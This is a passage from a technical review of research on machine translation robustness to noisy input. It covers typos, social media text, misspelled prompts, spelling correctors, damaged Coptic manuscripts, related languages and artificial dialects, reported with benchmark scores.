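Examples in the prompt helped only at the lowest error rate. The losses resemble those of much older systems. In the 2018 experiment with Chinese words that sound alike, an ordinary Transformer lost 4.6 points when a tenth of the eligible words were wrong. The two tests used different sentences and different errors, so comparing them doesn't measure how much GPT-3.5 improved on older systems. A wrong Chinese character also destroys more information than a wrong letter, because one character is often a whole word or a meaningful part of one.

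### Reddit comments and tweets

To find out whether the advantage holds for text that people wrote, Peters and Martins turned to MTNT, the collection of Reddit comments with professional translations. They also fine-tuned the two conventional translation systems on its training pairs. The scores are in COMET:

| Model | English–French | French–English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 80.07 |
| OPUS, fine-tuned | 79.37 | 81.67 |
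| NLLB | 79.20 | 80.70 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned | 80.85 | 82.60 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 82.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 84.72 |

GPT-3.5 led in both directions, though its developer disclosed no training on MTNT's pairs. Between clean text and Reddit comments, its lead over OPUS grew from 1.1 to 3.8 points for English–French and from 0.2 to 4.7 points for French–English.

Typos can explain only part of this. About 2.2% of the English tokens in MTNT are misspelled. If those misspellings do as much harm as random swaps, then according to the fitted lines they would lower OPUS's score by 1.5 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.1, which would explain about half of the growth in the English–French lead. The lines probably underestimate OPUS's losses at such a low rate, so the true share could be larger. The rest presumably comes from slang, topics and style, which a language model trained on broad data handles better.

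Peters and Martins could not isolate the effect of errors with MTNT, so they used MultiLexNorm, a data set that pairs social media posts, mostly tweets, with versions in which annotators had standardised the spelling. They took 1,967 English, 583 German and 531 Spanish sentences, in which 7% to 9% of the words were noisy. As far as they knew, nobody had used the data set for translation before.

It contains no translations, so they had to measure quality without references. Let $x_c$ be the cleaned sentence, and let $y_c$ and $y_n$ be a model's translations of the cleaned and the noisy version. They computed

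$$\Delta QE = QE(x_c, y_c) - QE(x_c, y_n)$$

where $QE$ is a version of COMET that predicts quality from the source sentence and the translation alone. Both terms use the cleaned source. A value near zero means that the noise did little harm:

| Model | English–German | German–English | English–Spanish | Spanish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
| NLLB | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
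| Tower | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The ranking is the same as on MTNT, but the gaps between models are much smaller than with synthetic typos. In English–German, OPUS lost 19 times as much as GPT-3.5 to swapped letters and about 6 times as much to the spelling in tweets. In Spanish–English it lost only 3 times as much. People on Twitter abbreviate words and spell them as they sound, and a model that can undo a random swap may still fail to interpret an abbreviation.

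Peters and Martins also compared each model's two translations directly. On BLEU, which measures word overlap, the German–English OPUS model was slightly more consistent than Tower (75.4 to 74.6), and only GPT-3.5 stood out, at 83.1. On COMET, which is meant to capture meaning, Tower was more consistent than OPUS (89.85 to 88.44). Tower apparently changed its wording when the spelling changed but mostly kept the meaning.

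### Repairing a small model or its input

A developer who needs a small, cheap model can still train it on errors. Based on the earlier experiments, an OPUS model would probably become very good at handling the kinds of synthetic error it was trained on. The 2024 comparison by Peters and Martins includes no translation model trained this way, so it doesn't show how close one would come to GPT-3.5 on synthetic typos or human errors.

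The main alternative to noise training is source correction, which repairs the spelling before translation and leaves the translation model unchanged, so it works even with a closed commercial system. Belinkov and Bisk had mixed results with Google's spell-checker, and Peters and Martins tried two newer correctors on English. The first, JamSpell, is a small program that chooses corrections based on three-word sequences and processes more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. The second is mT5-Large, a pretrained network with 1.2 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on a public collection of misspelled English.

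They first compared the corrected sentences with the originals, using chrF, the letter-overlap score from 0 to 100. Every word in the input contained an error:

| Error | Uncorrected | After JamSpell | After mT5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Deleted letter | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Doubled letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Neighbouring key | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |

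Both correctors did worst on deleted letters, where they have to supply missing characters. The test slightly favoured mT5, because Peters and Martins had selected the version that did best on corrupted sentences from another part of FLORES.

How much spelling correction helped depended on the translation model. OPUS gained more than 40 COMET points under heavy noise, NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 became slightly worse. A wrong correction replaces a typo with a correctly spelled but mistaken word, which removes the original letters from the translation model's input. GPT-3.5 was apparently better than the corrector at interpreting those letters.

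On clean text, correction lowered scores by at most half a point with JamSpell and 0.11 points with mT5. Many forms of noise training caused larger losses. But mT5-Large is about five times the size of the English–French OPUS model whose input it corrects, so JamSpell is the realistic option for a developer who chose OPUS for its speed.

Correction failed on Reddit comments. These are the COMET scores for English–French:

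| Correction | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
| mT5-Large | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |

Every model lost at least a point with either corrector. The comments contain few misspellings but many names and slang words that a corrector can mistake for errors. With Tower as the translation model, mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations and harmed 34.5%, while JamSpell improved 9.4% and harmed 23.8%.

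The bottom row of the table shows the score when the best of the three versions is chosen for each sentence. This adds about one point, which Peters and Martins take as a sign that better correctors could be useful. The figure is optimistic, since picking the highest of three scores for each sentence raises the average even when the differences are random. Even so, OPUS and NLLB scored higher after fine-tuning on MTNT.

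### Errors in the instructions

Users of a language model make mistakes in the instruction as well as in the source sentence. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, corrupted only the English instruction and left the source sentence and the names of the two languages intact. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from around 2024. The language pairs were Czech–Ukrainian, English–Chinese and German with English, with 500 text segments for each.

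They took four instructions from systems in a 2024 translation competition and wrote programs that imitated different users. One made common misspellings and typos, for example, and another used the simple phrasing of a beginner in English. A control program replaced letters completely at random. For each kind of error, they calculated the correlation between the quality of the translation and the similarity of the corrupted instruction to the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality fell steadily as the instruction moved away from its original form:

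| Errors in the instruction | Example | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | "Reaajaky fgo trormm" | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | "Tranzlate thees from" | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with misspellings | | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings and typos | "Tranzlate dhiss from" | 0.49 |
| Beginner's phrasing with misspellings | | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | "version of this pls" | 0.44 |
| Beginner's phrasing | "Make this text in" | 0.18 |

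Misspellings thus harmed translations more consistently than clumsy phrasing did. But a correlation does not show how many points were lost, and in absolute terms the choice of instruction mattered more than most realistic errors. A good instruction with a few typos often produced better translations than a poor one without any. Common misspellings had no measurable relation to quality with one short instruction, and another instruction worked better after the beginner's rewording.

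Schmidtová and colleagues then read the lowest-scoring outputs and a sample of the others. For most models, the translation itself had changed little, and the scores fell because the model added text around it, such as a repeat of the source sentence or the phrase "here is your translation". GPT-4o-mini, however, added little text, and its lower scores were more likely to reflect worse translations.

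Heavily corrupted instructions also made every model answer in the wrong language more often. COMET can miss this error, for example by giving a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. Zouhar and colleagues also list this among the metric's pitfalls. Schmidtová and colleagues therefore also reported chrF and checked the language of each output with a separate program.

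Even instructions that no person could read often led to a valid translation. Some models treated the garbled text as a cipher, and others tried to repair it first. The names of the languages and the source sentence were still legible, and training data from the web contains many passages in which a sentence and its translation follow such labels. The experiment therefore tests whether models recognise the task. It provides little evidence about typos in the source sentence, where the damaged words are the ones the model has to translate.

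### Why large models tolerate typos

A model can be large and multilingual and still handle typos badly. Size and multilingual training could each explain why OPUS lost more than the others in the main comparison, since the OPUS models are at least 14 times smaller and only they were limited to one language pair. To test both explanations, Peters and Martins repeated the English–French swap experiment with three more models. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters lost about as little as the version with 3.3 billion, but M2M, an older multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS.

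Size may matter within one model family, because an NLLB model with 600 million parameters fell between the extremes. But its developers trained it to imitate a model with 54 billion parameters, so it differs from the others in more than size.

The tokenizer could also make a difference, since some tokenizers break up misspelled words less than others. Peters and Martins counted the average number of pieces per English word:

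| Tokenizer | Clean | Neighbouring-key typos | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 117% |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 57% |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 80% |

OPUS has both the largest increase and the largest loss of quality, but the other three do not rank in the same order on both measures. NLLB's tokenizer was the least disturbed, yet in English–French translation NLLB lost three times as much quality as GPT-3.5 to this kind of typo.

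Korean provides a stricter test. Tower splits a clean Korean word into 6.37 pieces on average, so the pieces are close to single letters and a typo changes only a few of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between the pieces of clean text and those of the same text with swapped letters was 50.0 for Tower and 27.6 for NLLB. Tower still did slightly worse than NLLB on this text, with a slope of −26.16 compared with −22.89, although it should have done better if overlap determined robustness.

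The remaining explanation is the training data. Web pages are full of typos, so a model trained on enough of them will have been exposed to "recieve" in many of the places where "receive" belongs. Large models would then have had unplanned training on noise. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest this to explain why random letters in their instructions did more harm than realistic misspellings. Their comparison is slightly uneven, because the random program could replace every letter while the realistic one stopped at an error probability of 40%, and a wider range of damage tends to produce a higher correlation.

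Tower's results offer some indirect support. Tower is based on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text. Averaged over the four languages, Tower's slope for swapped letters was −18.5 when the typos were in English and −27.8 when they were in another language. NLLB, which was trained on translated sentences in many languages, had almost equal averages of −21.2 and −20.5. GPT-3.5's weakness in Korean fits the same pattern, if its training data contained much less Korean than English. But reversing the translation direction also changes the language the model writes, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

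Memory of common misspellings can't fully explain this tolerance. GPT-3.5 lost only about 4 points on English text with a random swap in every word, and many of those misspellings must have been rare in its training data or absent from it. The model must also have learned something more general about how damaged words relate to intact ones, or how to infer a word from neighbours that are also damaged. Determining the cause would require comparing two large models whose training data differ only in the number of typos, and Peters and Martins leave the question to further work.

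Research on the inside of translation models partly shows how such a repair could work. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) found that the encoder first detects a grammatical error and then moves the representation of the wrong word towards that of the correct form. Much of this happens in certain attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that pass information between words, and the models relied on these heads more after fine-tuning for robustness. Grammatical errors mostly leave a word's pieces familiar, but a typo can break them up, so tolerance of typos may not depend on the same heads.

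## 2024 to 2026: where training on corrupted text is still used

Large general models already tolerate typos in widely written languages. Much of the recent work on training with corrupted text deals with other kinds of input, such as damaged manuscripts and dialects with almost no training data.

### Damaged Coptic manuscripts

Coptic is the last stage of the Egyptian language. Its manuscripts have gaps, and text-recognition software often misreads its letters because several look alike. In *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French*, Chaoui and Khoury simulated these gaps and misreadings and trained translation models on the corrupted text. They matched Coptic Bible verses with three French translations, which gave about 70,800 pairs, and kept four books of the New Testament for testing. They converted the Coptic into Latin letters because most pretrained models do not cover its alphabet.

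Their program corrupts only the Coptic side. In a verse chosen for corruption, every character goes through three independent draws:

| Damage | Probability per character | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with a gap | 2% | Missing or damaged fragments |
| Swap with a neighbour | 2% | Spelling mistakes and variants |
| Replace with a similar-looking letter | 10% | Misread characters |

A character that has a look-alike escapes all three with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 86%. A six-letter word of such characters therefore contains an error about 58% of the time. Real damage can be worse. Chaoui and Khoury cite a study in which software recognised as few as 62% of the characters in ancient texts.

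They made five versions of the corpus, with 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the verses corrupted. All five were the same size, so the noise-trained models received no extra training, which had been a possible explanation for the gains in several earlier experiments. On each version they fine-tuned two pretrained models. "Helsinki", with 248 million parameters, had learned from Bible translations in more than 100 languages, including Coptic. "Hiero", with 484 million, came from a project on Egyptian hieroglyphs. These are the COMET scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with none, half or all of the test verses corrupted:

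| Training verses corrupted | Helsinki, none | Helsinki, half | Helsinki, all | Hiero, none | Hiero, half | Hiero, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.731 | 0.650 | 0.579 | 0.682 | 0.582 | 0.486 |
| 10% | 0.733 | 0.695 | 0.665 | 0.679 | 0.630 | 0.592 |
| 30% | 0.727 | 0.701 | 0.675 | 0.679 | 0.643 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.647 | 0.627 |
| 100% | 0.719 | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.629 |

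Corrupting a tenth of the training verses recovered 57% of the score Helsinki had lost on fully damaged text, without lowering its score on clean text. Corrupting all of them recovered 72% but lowered the clean-text score by 0.012. Chaoui and Khoury recommend corrupting 50% as a general compromise. For Helsinki, though, 10% worked better when only a tenth of the test verses were damaged, and 50% worked slightly better when three tenths were.

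The test damage came from the same program and list of look-alikes as the training damage. The program also removes letters one at a time, whereas a hole in a page tends to remove several neighbouring letters. Helsinki may have had another advantage, because all four test books are from the New Testament and its original training data included a different Coptic text of the New Testament. Hiero had no such exposure and shows the same pattern.

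Chaoui and Khoury found that Helsinki, which nominally covers both languages, scored only 0.248 before fine-tuning. A current large general language model might translate Coptic much better than that, whether or not the text is damaged, but they did not test one.

### A related language as a kind of misspelling

Many languages without a parallel corpus closely resemble a language that has a large one. The Hindi word "lagta", for instance, is "laagata" in Bhojpuri, a related language of northern India. In *CharSpan*, Maurya, Kejriwal and colleagues (2024) treated such words as misspellings. They corrupted the source side of a Hindi–English corpus, trained a model on it, and gave the model Bhojpuri to translate. They stress that this is a technical device and not a claim that Bhojpuri is misspelled Hindi.

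Their program picks random places in a sentence and, at each one, either deletes a span of one to three characters or replaces it with one random character. It continues until it has altered 9% to 11% of the sentence. In Spanish, for example, replacing the "ch" in "noche" ("night") with "t" would give "note", which is close to the Galician "noite".

Maurya and colleagues trained models from scratch on Hindi and Marathi, Spanish and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. They tested them on twelve related languages for which the models had no parallel training data. The average chrF scores for translation into English were:

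| Training | chrF |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.06 |
| BPE-dropout | 39.00 |
| Single-letter errors | 41.52 |
| Span errors | 42.82 |
| Span errors and BPE-dropout | 43.37 |

Training on single-letter errors, much like those of 2019, produced nearly three quarters of the gain from training on span errors. The models in the table had learned their subword vocabulary from the corrupted text, which isn't possible with a model that is already pretrained. When Maurya and colleagues fixed the vocabulary before adding span errors, most of the gain remained. The twelve scores from that test average 41.8, although the paper gives the average as 40.16.

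The method depends on shared vocabulary. To measure this, Maurya and colleagues used the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of letters that occurs in both texts in the same order:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{|\text{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

The similarity between "lagta" and "laagata" is 5/7, or 0.71. Whole languages score lower. A poster by Maurya and colleagues lists 0.58 for Hindi and Magahi and 0.45 for Hindi and Bhojpuri. Span errors added 7.3 points for Punjabi (similarity 0.40) but only 0.6 for Tamil (0.15). When the training corpus combined Hindi with four less similar Indian languages, span errors lowered the scores of four of the five test languages.

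Hamada, Akiba and Tsukada (2026), in *低資源言語の機械翻訳における類似言語データへの言語固有の単語レベルノイズ注入*, replaced the random letters with real vocabulary. Their program exchanges a Hindi word for a Magahi word with a similar spelling, which requires a collection of Magahi text but no translations. It first draws the number of letter edits $k$ that should separate the two words:

$$P(k) \propto 0.5^k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 5$$

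About half of the replacements thus differ from the original by a single edit. Among the Magahi words at the chosen distance, the program favours frequent ones. They did the same with Bengali and Assamese, and obtained these BLEU scores for translation into English:

| Training | Magahi | Assamese | Assamese, with real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 16.46 | 5.49 | 19.07 |
| Span errors | 22.72 | 10.44 | 21.46 |
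| Similar real words | 24.33 | 12.92 | 21.44 |

Replacing source words with real words worked better than span errors for the language the words came from, but about equally well for six other relatives of Hindi. Adding about 53,000 real Assamese–English pairs and a smaller Manipuri set reduced the benefit of either kind of noise from 5–7.4 points to about 2.4. The program does not check the meaning of the replacements, so some presumably contradict the English translation, but this apparently did little harm at a noise rate of 10%.

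Both groups trained their models from scratch and left pretrained models to future work. It is therefore uncertain how much adding noise would help a large model already pretrained on some Magahi or Bhojpuri text.

### Artificial dialects for pretrained models

Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *DialUp! Modeling the Language Continuum by Adapting Models to Dialects*, applied the idea to models that were already trained. They noted that dialects differ from a standard language in regular ways, so they defined each artificial dialect by a fixed list of changes. In one version, the program changes each sound with a probability of 5%, each suffix with 30%, and each function word (such as an article or preposition) with 50%. It almost never replaces other words whole. The substitutes sound similar to the originals; in an Italian example, "sta per accadere" ("is about to happen") becomes "zta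 ber accadere".

For each of six language groups, they fine-tuned two models on 100,000 sentence pairs from one well-resourced language, such as Italian for the Romance group. One was M2M, the translation model with 1.2 billion parameters that had coped badly with typos in Peters and Martins' comparison. The other was Aya-23, a general language model with 8 billion. As a control, Bafna and colleagues also fine-tuned on text with random letters and words exchanged. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English and the change after fine-tuning, for language varieties that the untreated model translated poorly (below 25 BLEU):

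| Language group | M2M, untreated | Random errors | Artificial dialects | Aya, untreated | Random errors | Artificial dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 9.6 | +0.6 | +11.5 | 17.1 | +1.9 | +7.9 |
| Indic | 12.6 | +0.4 | +5.0 | 20.4 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| French-related creoles | 5.9 | +0.9 | +2.7 | 7.3 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| Turkic | 5.0 | +0.2 | +2.5 | 7.9 | +1.1 | +2.9 |
| Austronesian | 10.8 | +0.2 | +1.9 | 7.6 | −0.4 | +2.1 |
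| Arabic | 20.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 | 23.5 | −2.3 | +0.4 |
| Average | 10.7 | +0.4 | +4.1 | 14.0 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

Fine-tuning on the clean sentences alone changed the averages by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, so almost all the improvement came from the artificial dialects.

Random errors helped surprisingly little here, given that single-letter errors had produced most of the gain in the *CharSpan* experiments. The amount of training could explain the difference. Maurya and colleagues trained new models on up to 13.6 million pairs, while Bafna and colleagues made one pass through 100,000 pairs and updated only a small set of added parameters. A network may need many more examples to learn from random errors than from regular ones. The random control also exchanged whole words, which destroys more information. No experiment has compared the two kinds of noise under the same training conditions.

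The gains were largest where the untreated model was weakest. Varieties very close to the standard language, such as Malay, and very distant ones, such as Samoan, benefited little. Written Arabic dialects differ from standard Arabic mostly in vocabulary and grammar, differences the program barely imitates. The Arabic test sentences were also unusually close to the standard language.

Bafna and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a form of source correction that replaced the dialect's function words with their standard equivalents before translation. This added 12.0 points for M2M on Indic languages, more than twice the gain from artificial dialects. But it lowered Aya's scores on the creoles by 3.3 points, because Aya is bad at translating even Haitian, the standard language of that group. Combining the two methods raised the average gain to 6.1 points for M2M and 4.1 for Aya.

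Aya's low scores show that a general language model of this size had not solved the problem by itself. Bafna and colleagues did not test a larger model, and they warn that even the improved translations may be incoherent.

### What changes inside a model trained on errors

Training on errors brings the encoder's representations of damaged and intact text closer together. Maurya and colleagues measured this for Hindi sentences and their Magahi versions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.809 in the ordinary model, 0.897 after training on single-letter errors, and 0.913 after training on span errors.

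Issam and colleagues followed individual wrong words through the encoder. They inserted one grammar error per sentence, using methods that Anastasopoulos and colleagues had developed to imitate learners of English. They then fine-tuned the encoders of four kinds of translation model on either the clean or the corrupted version of the same parliamentary speeches, which separates the effect of the errors from that of further training. The table shows how many COMET points, on a scale from 0 to 100, each English–Spanish model lost when the test sentences contained an error:

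| Model | Articles: untreated | Tuned on clean text | Tuned on errors | Prepositions: untreated | Tuned on clean text | Tuned on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| M2M | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| mBART | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| NLLB | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Fine-tuning on text with errors removed nearly all the damage from wrong articles and 65% to 80% of the damage from wrong prepositions. On clean sentences, the resulting models did about as well as those fine-tuned on clean text.

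To find out where the encoder detects errors, Issam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the word representations at each layer whether a word was wrong. Its accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers. In models trained on errors, it fell in the deeper layers, as would be expected if the encoder had removed the signs of the error by then.

They also compared the representations of the wrong words, $\tilde{W}$, with those of the correct words, $W$, at each layer:

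$$\text{distance} = 1 - \text{CKA}(\tilde{W}, W)$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. The distance between the vectors for the wrong and the correct word generally shrank from layer to layer even in models not trained on errors, partly because the two words share the same context. After training on errors, the distance fell almost to zero in most cases.

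This is evidence for the correction step described earlier. CKA alone does not prove it, because rotation does not change the score, so two sets of vectors can have the same arrangement but lie in different places. But Issam and colleagues kept the decoder fixed during fine-tuning, and it translated the corrupted sentences almost as well as the clean ones, so the encoder must have produced representations that the original decoder could use.

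Fine-tuning only the encoder made the models about as robust as fine-tuning the whole network, but fine-tuning only the decoder did not. A developer can therefore leave a large part of the model unchanged. Issam and colleagues tested only synthetic errors and relatively small models. Most large language models have no separate encoder, and Issam and colleagues only conjecture that the early layers of these models work like one.

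### Noisy examples in the prompt

A developer can put example translations of noisy sentences in a large language model's prompt instead of training the model on them. Pan, Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Translation Robustness from Noisy-Source In-context Demonstrations?*, tested this with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each example paired a corrupted source sentence with its correct translation, as in noise training, but the model's parameters stayed the same.

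For every test sentence, their program selected the most similar sentences from a collection. The examples were clean, corrupted in various ways, or corrupted in the same way as the test sentence. The test errors affected 30% of the words. For character errors in Chinese, the program inserted or substituted characters with the same sound. The table shows BLEU scores with five examples, for Baichuan2-13B from Chinese into English and Qwen-14B from Indonesian into Chinese:

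| Examples | Baichuan2, clean input | Character errors | Word errors | Qwen, clean input | Character errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.77 | 11.97 | 9.53 | 24.25 | 13.51 | 14.51 |
| Clean | 25.86 | 20.64 | 18.10 | 26.01 | 15.98 | 16.20 |
| Mixed errors | 26.45 | 21.98 | 18.57 | 26.15 | 18.16 | 17.57 |
| Same errors as input | 25.86 | 22.35 | 17.59 | 26.01 | 18.12 | 17.45 |

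For Baichuan2, most of the improvement came from having examples, corrupted or not. Corrupting them recovered up to a third of the points that Baichuan2 still lost to character errors, and about a fifth of those Qwen still lost. Translation of clean input did not get worse. But Baichuan2 did slightly worse on word errors when the examples contained only word errors. Matching the examples to the input also requires the developer to know what kind of error to expect.

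Results on social media posts were much less encouraging. On Chinese posts, the smaller Baichuan2 model averaged 15.40 with no examples, 16.61 with one noisy example and 14.08 with five. Pan and colleagues had no clean versions of these posts for comparison, so the gain from one example may not have come from its noise.

These models did not solve the problem unaided. Qwen lost 10 points to character errors even when given five clean examples. However, the models date from 2023, and the experiment included no larger ones.

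### False information beside an intact sentence

Some translation systems look up background information and add it to the prompt. For the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon", a helpful search result would give the meaning, "down the drain". In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the result is wrong, for example "to good use". Because the method corrupts this added context and leaves the source sentence intact, it is related to noise training but is not an example of it.

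Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on idioms whose context gave the opposite meaning, with correct translations as targets. They also included some examples without context. Another language model then rated from 0 to 3 how well each translation conveyed the idiom. The French–English score rose from 0.7 to 1.8 when the context gave a false meaning, but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 when it gave a correct one. The Hindi–English score rose from 0.3 to 0.8 with a false meaning and fell from 2.1 to 1.7 with a correct one.

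The model had mostly learned to rely less on the context, whether or not the context was true. In French, it adopted false meanings in 11% of cases, down from 68%, but its use of correct meanings also fell, from 67% to 30%. This second drop was to be expected, since the training data contained no correct meanings. Adding some made the drop smaller in all three languages tested but did not eliminate it.

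Generally capable models were still vulnerable to false context. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar weakness on three idiom collections, and Qwen3-8B did worse with false context when it reasoned before answering. Sun and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would help these models. A newer proposal, *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to make retrieval selective.
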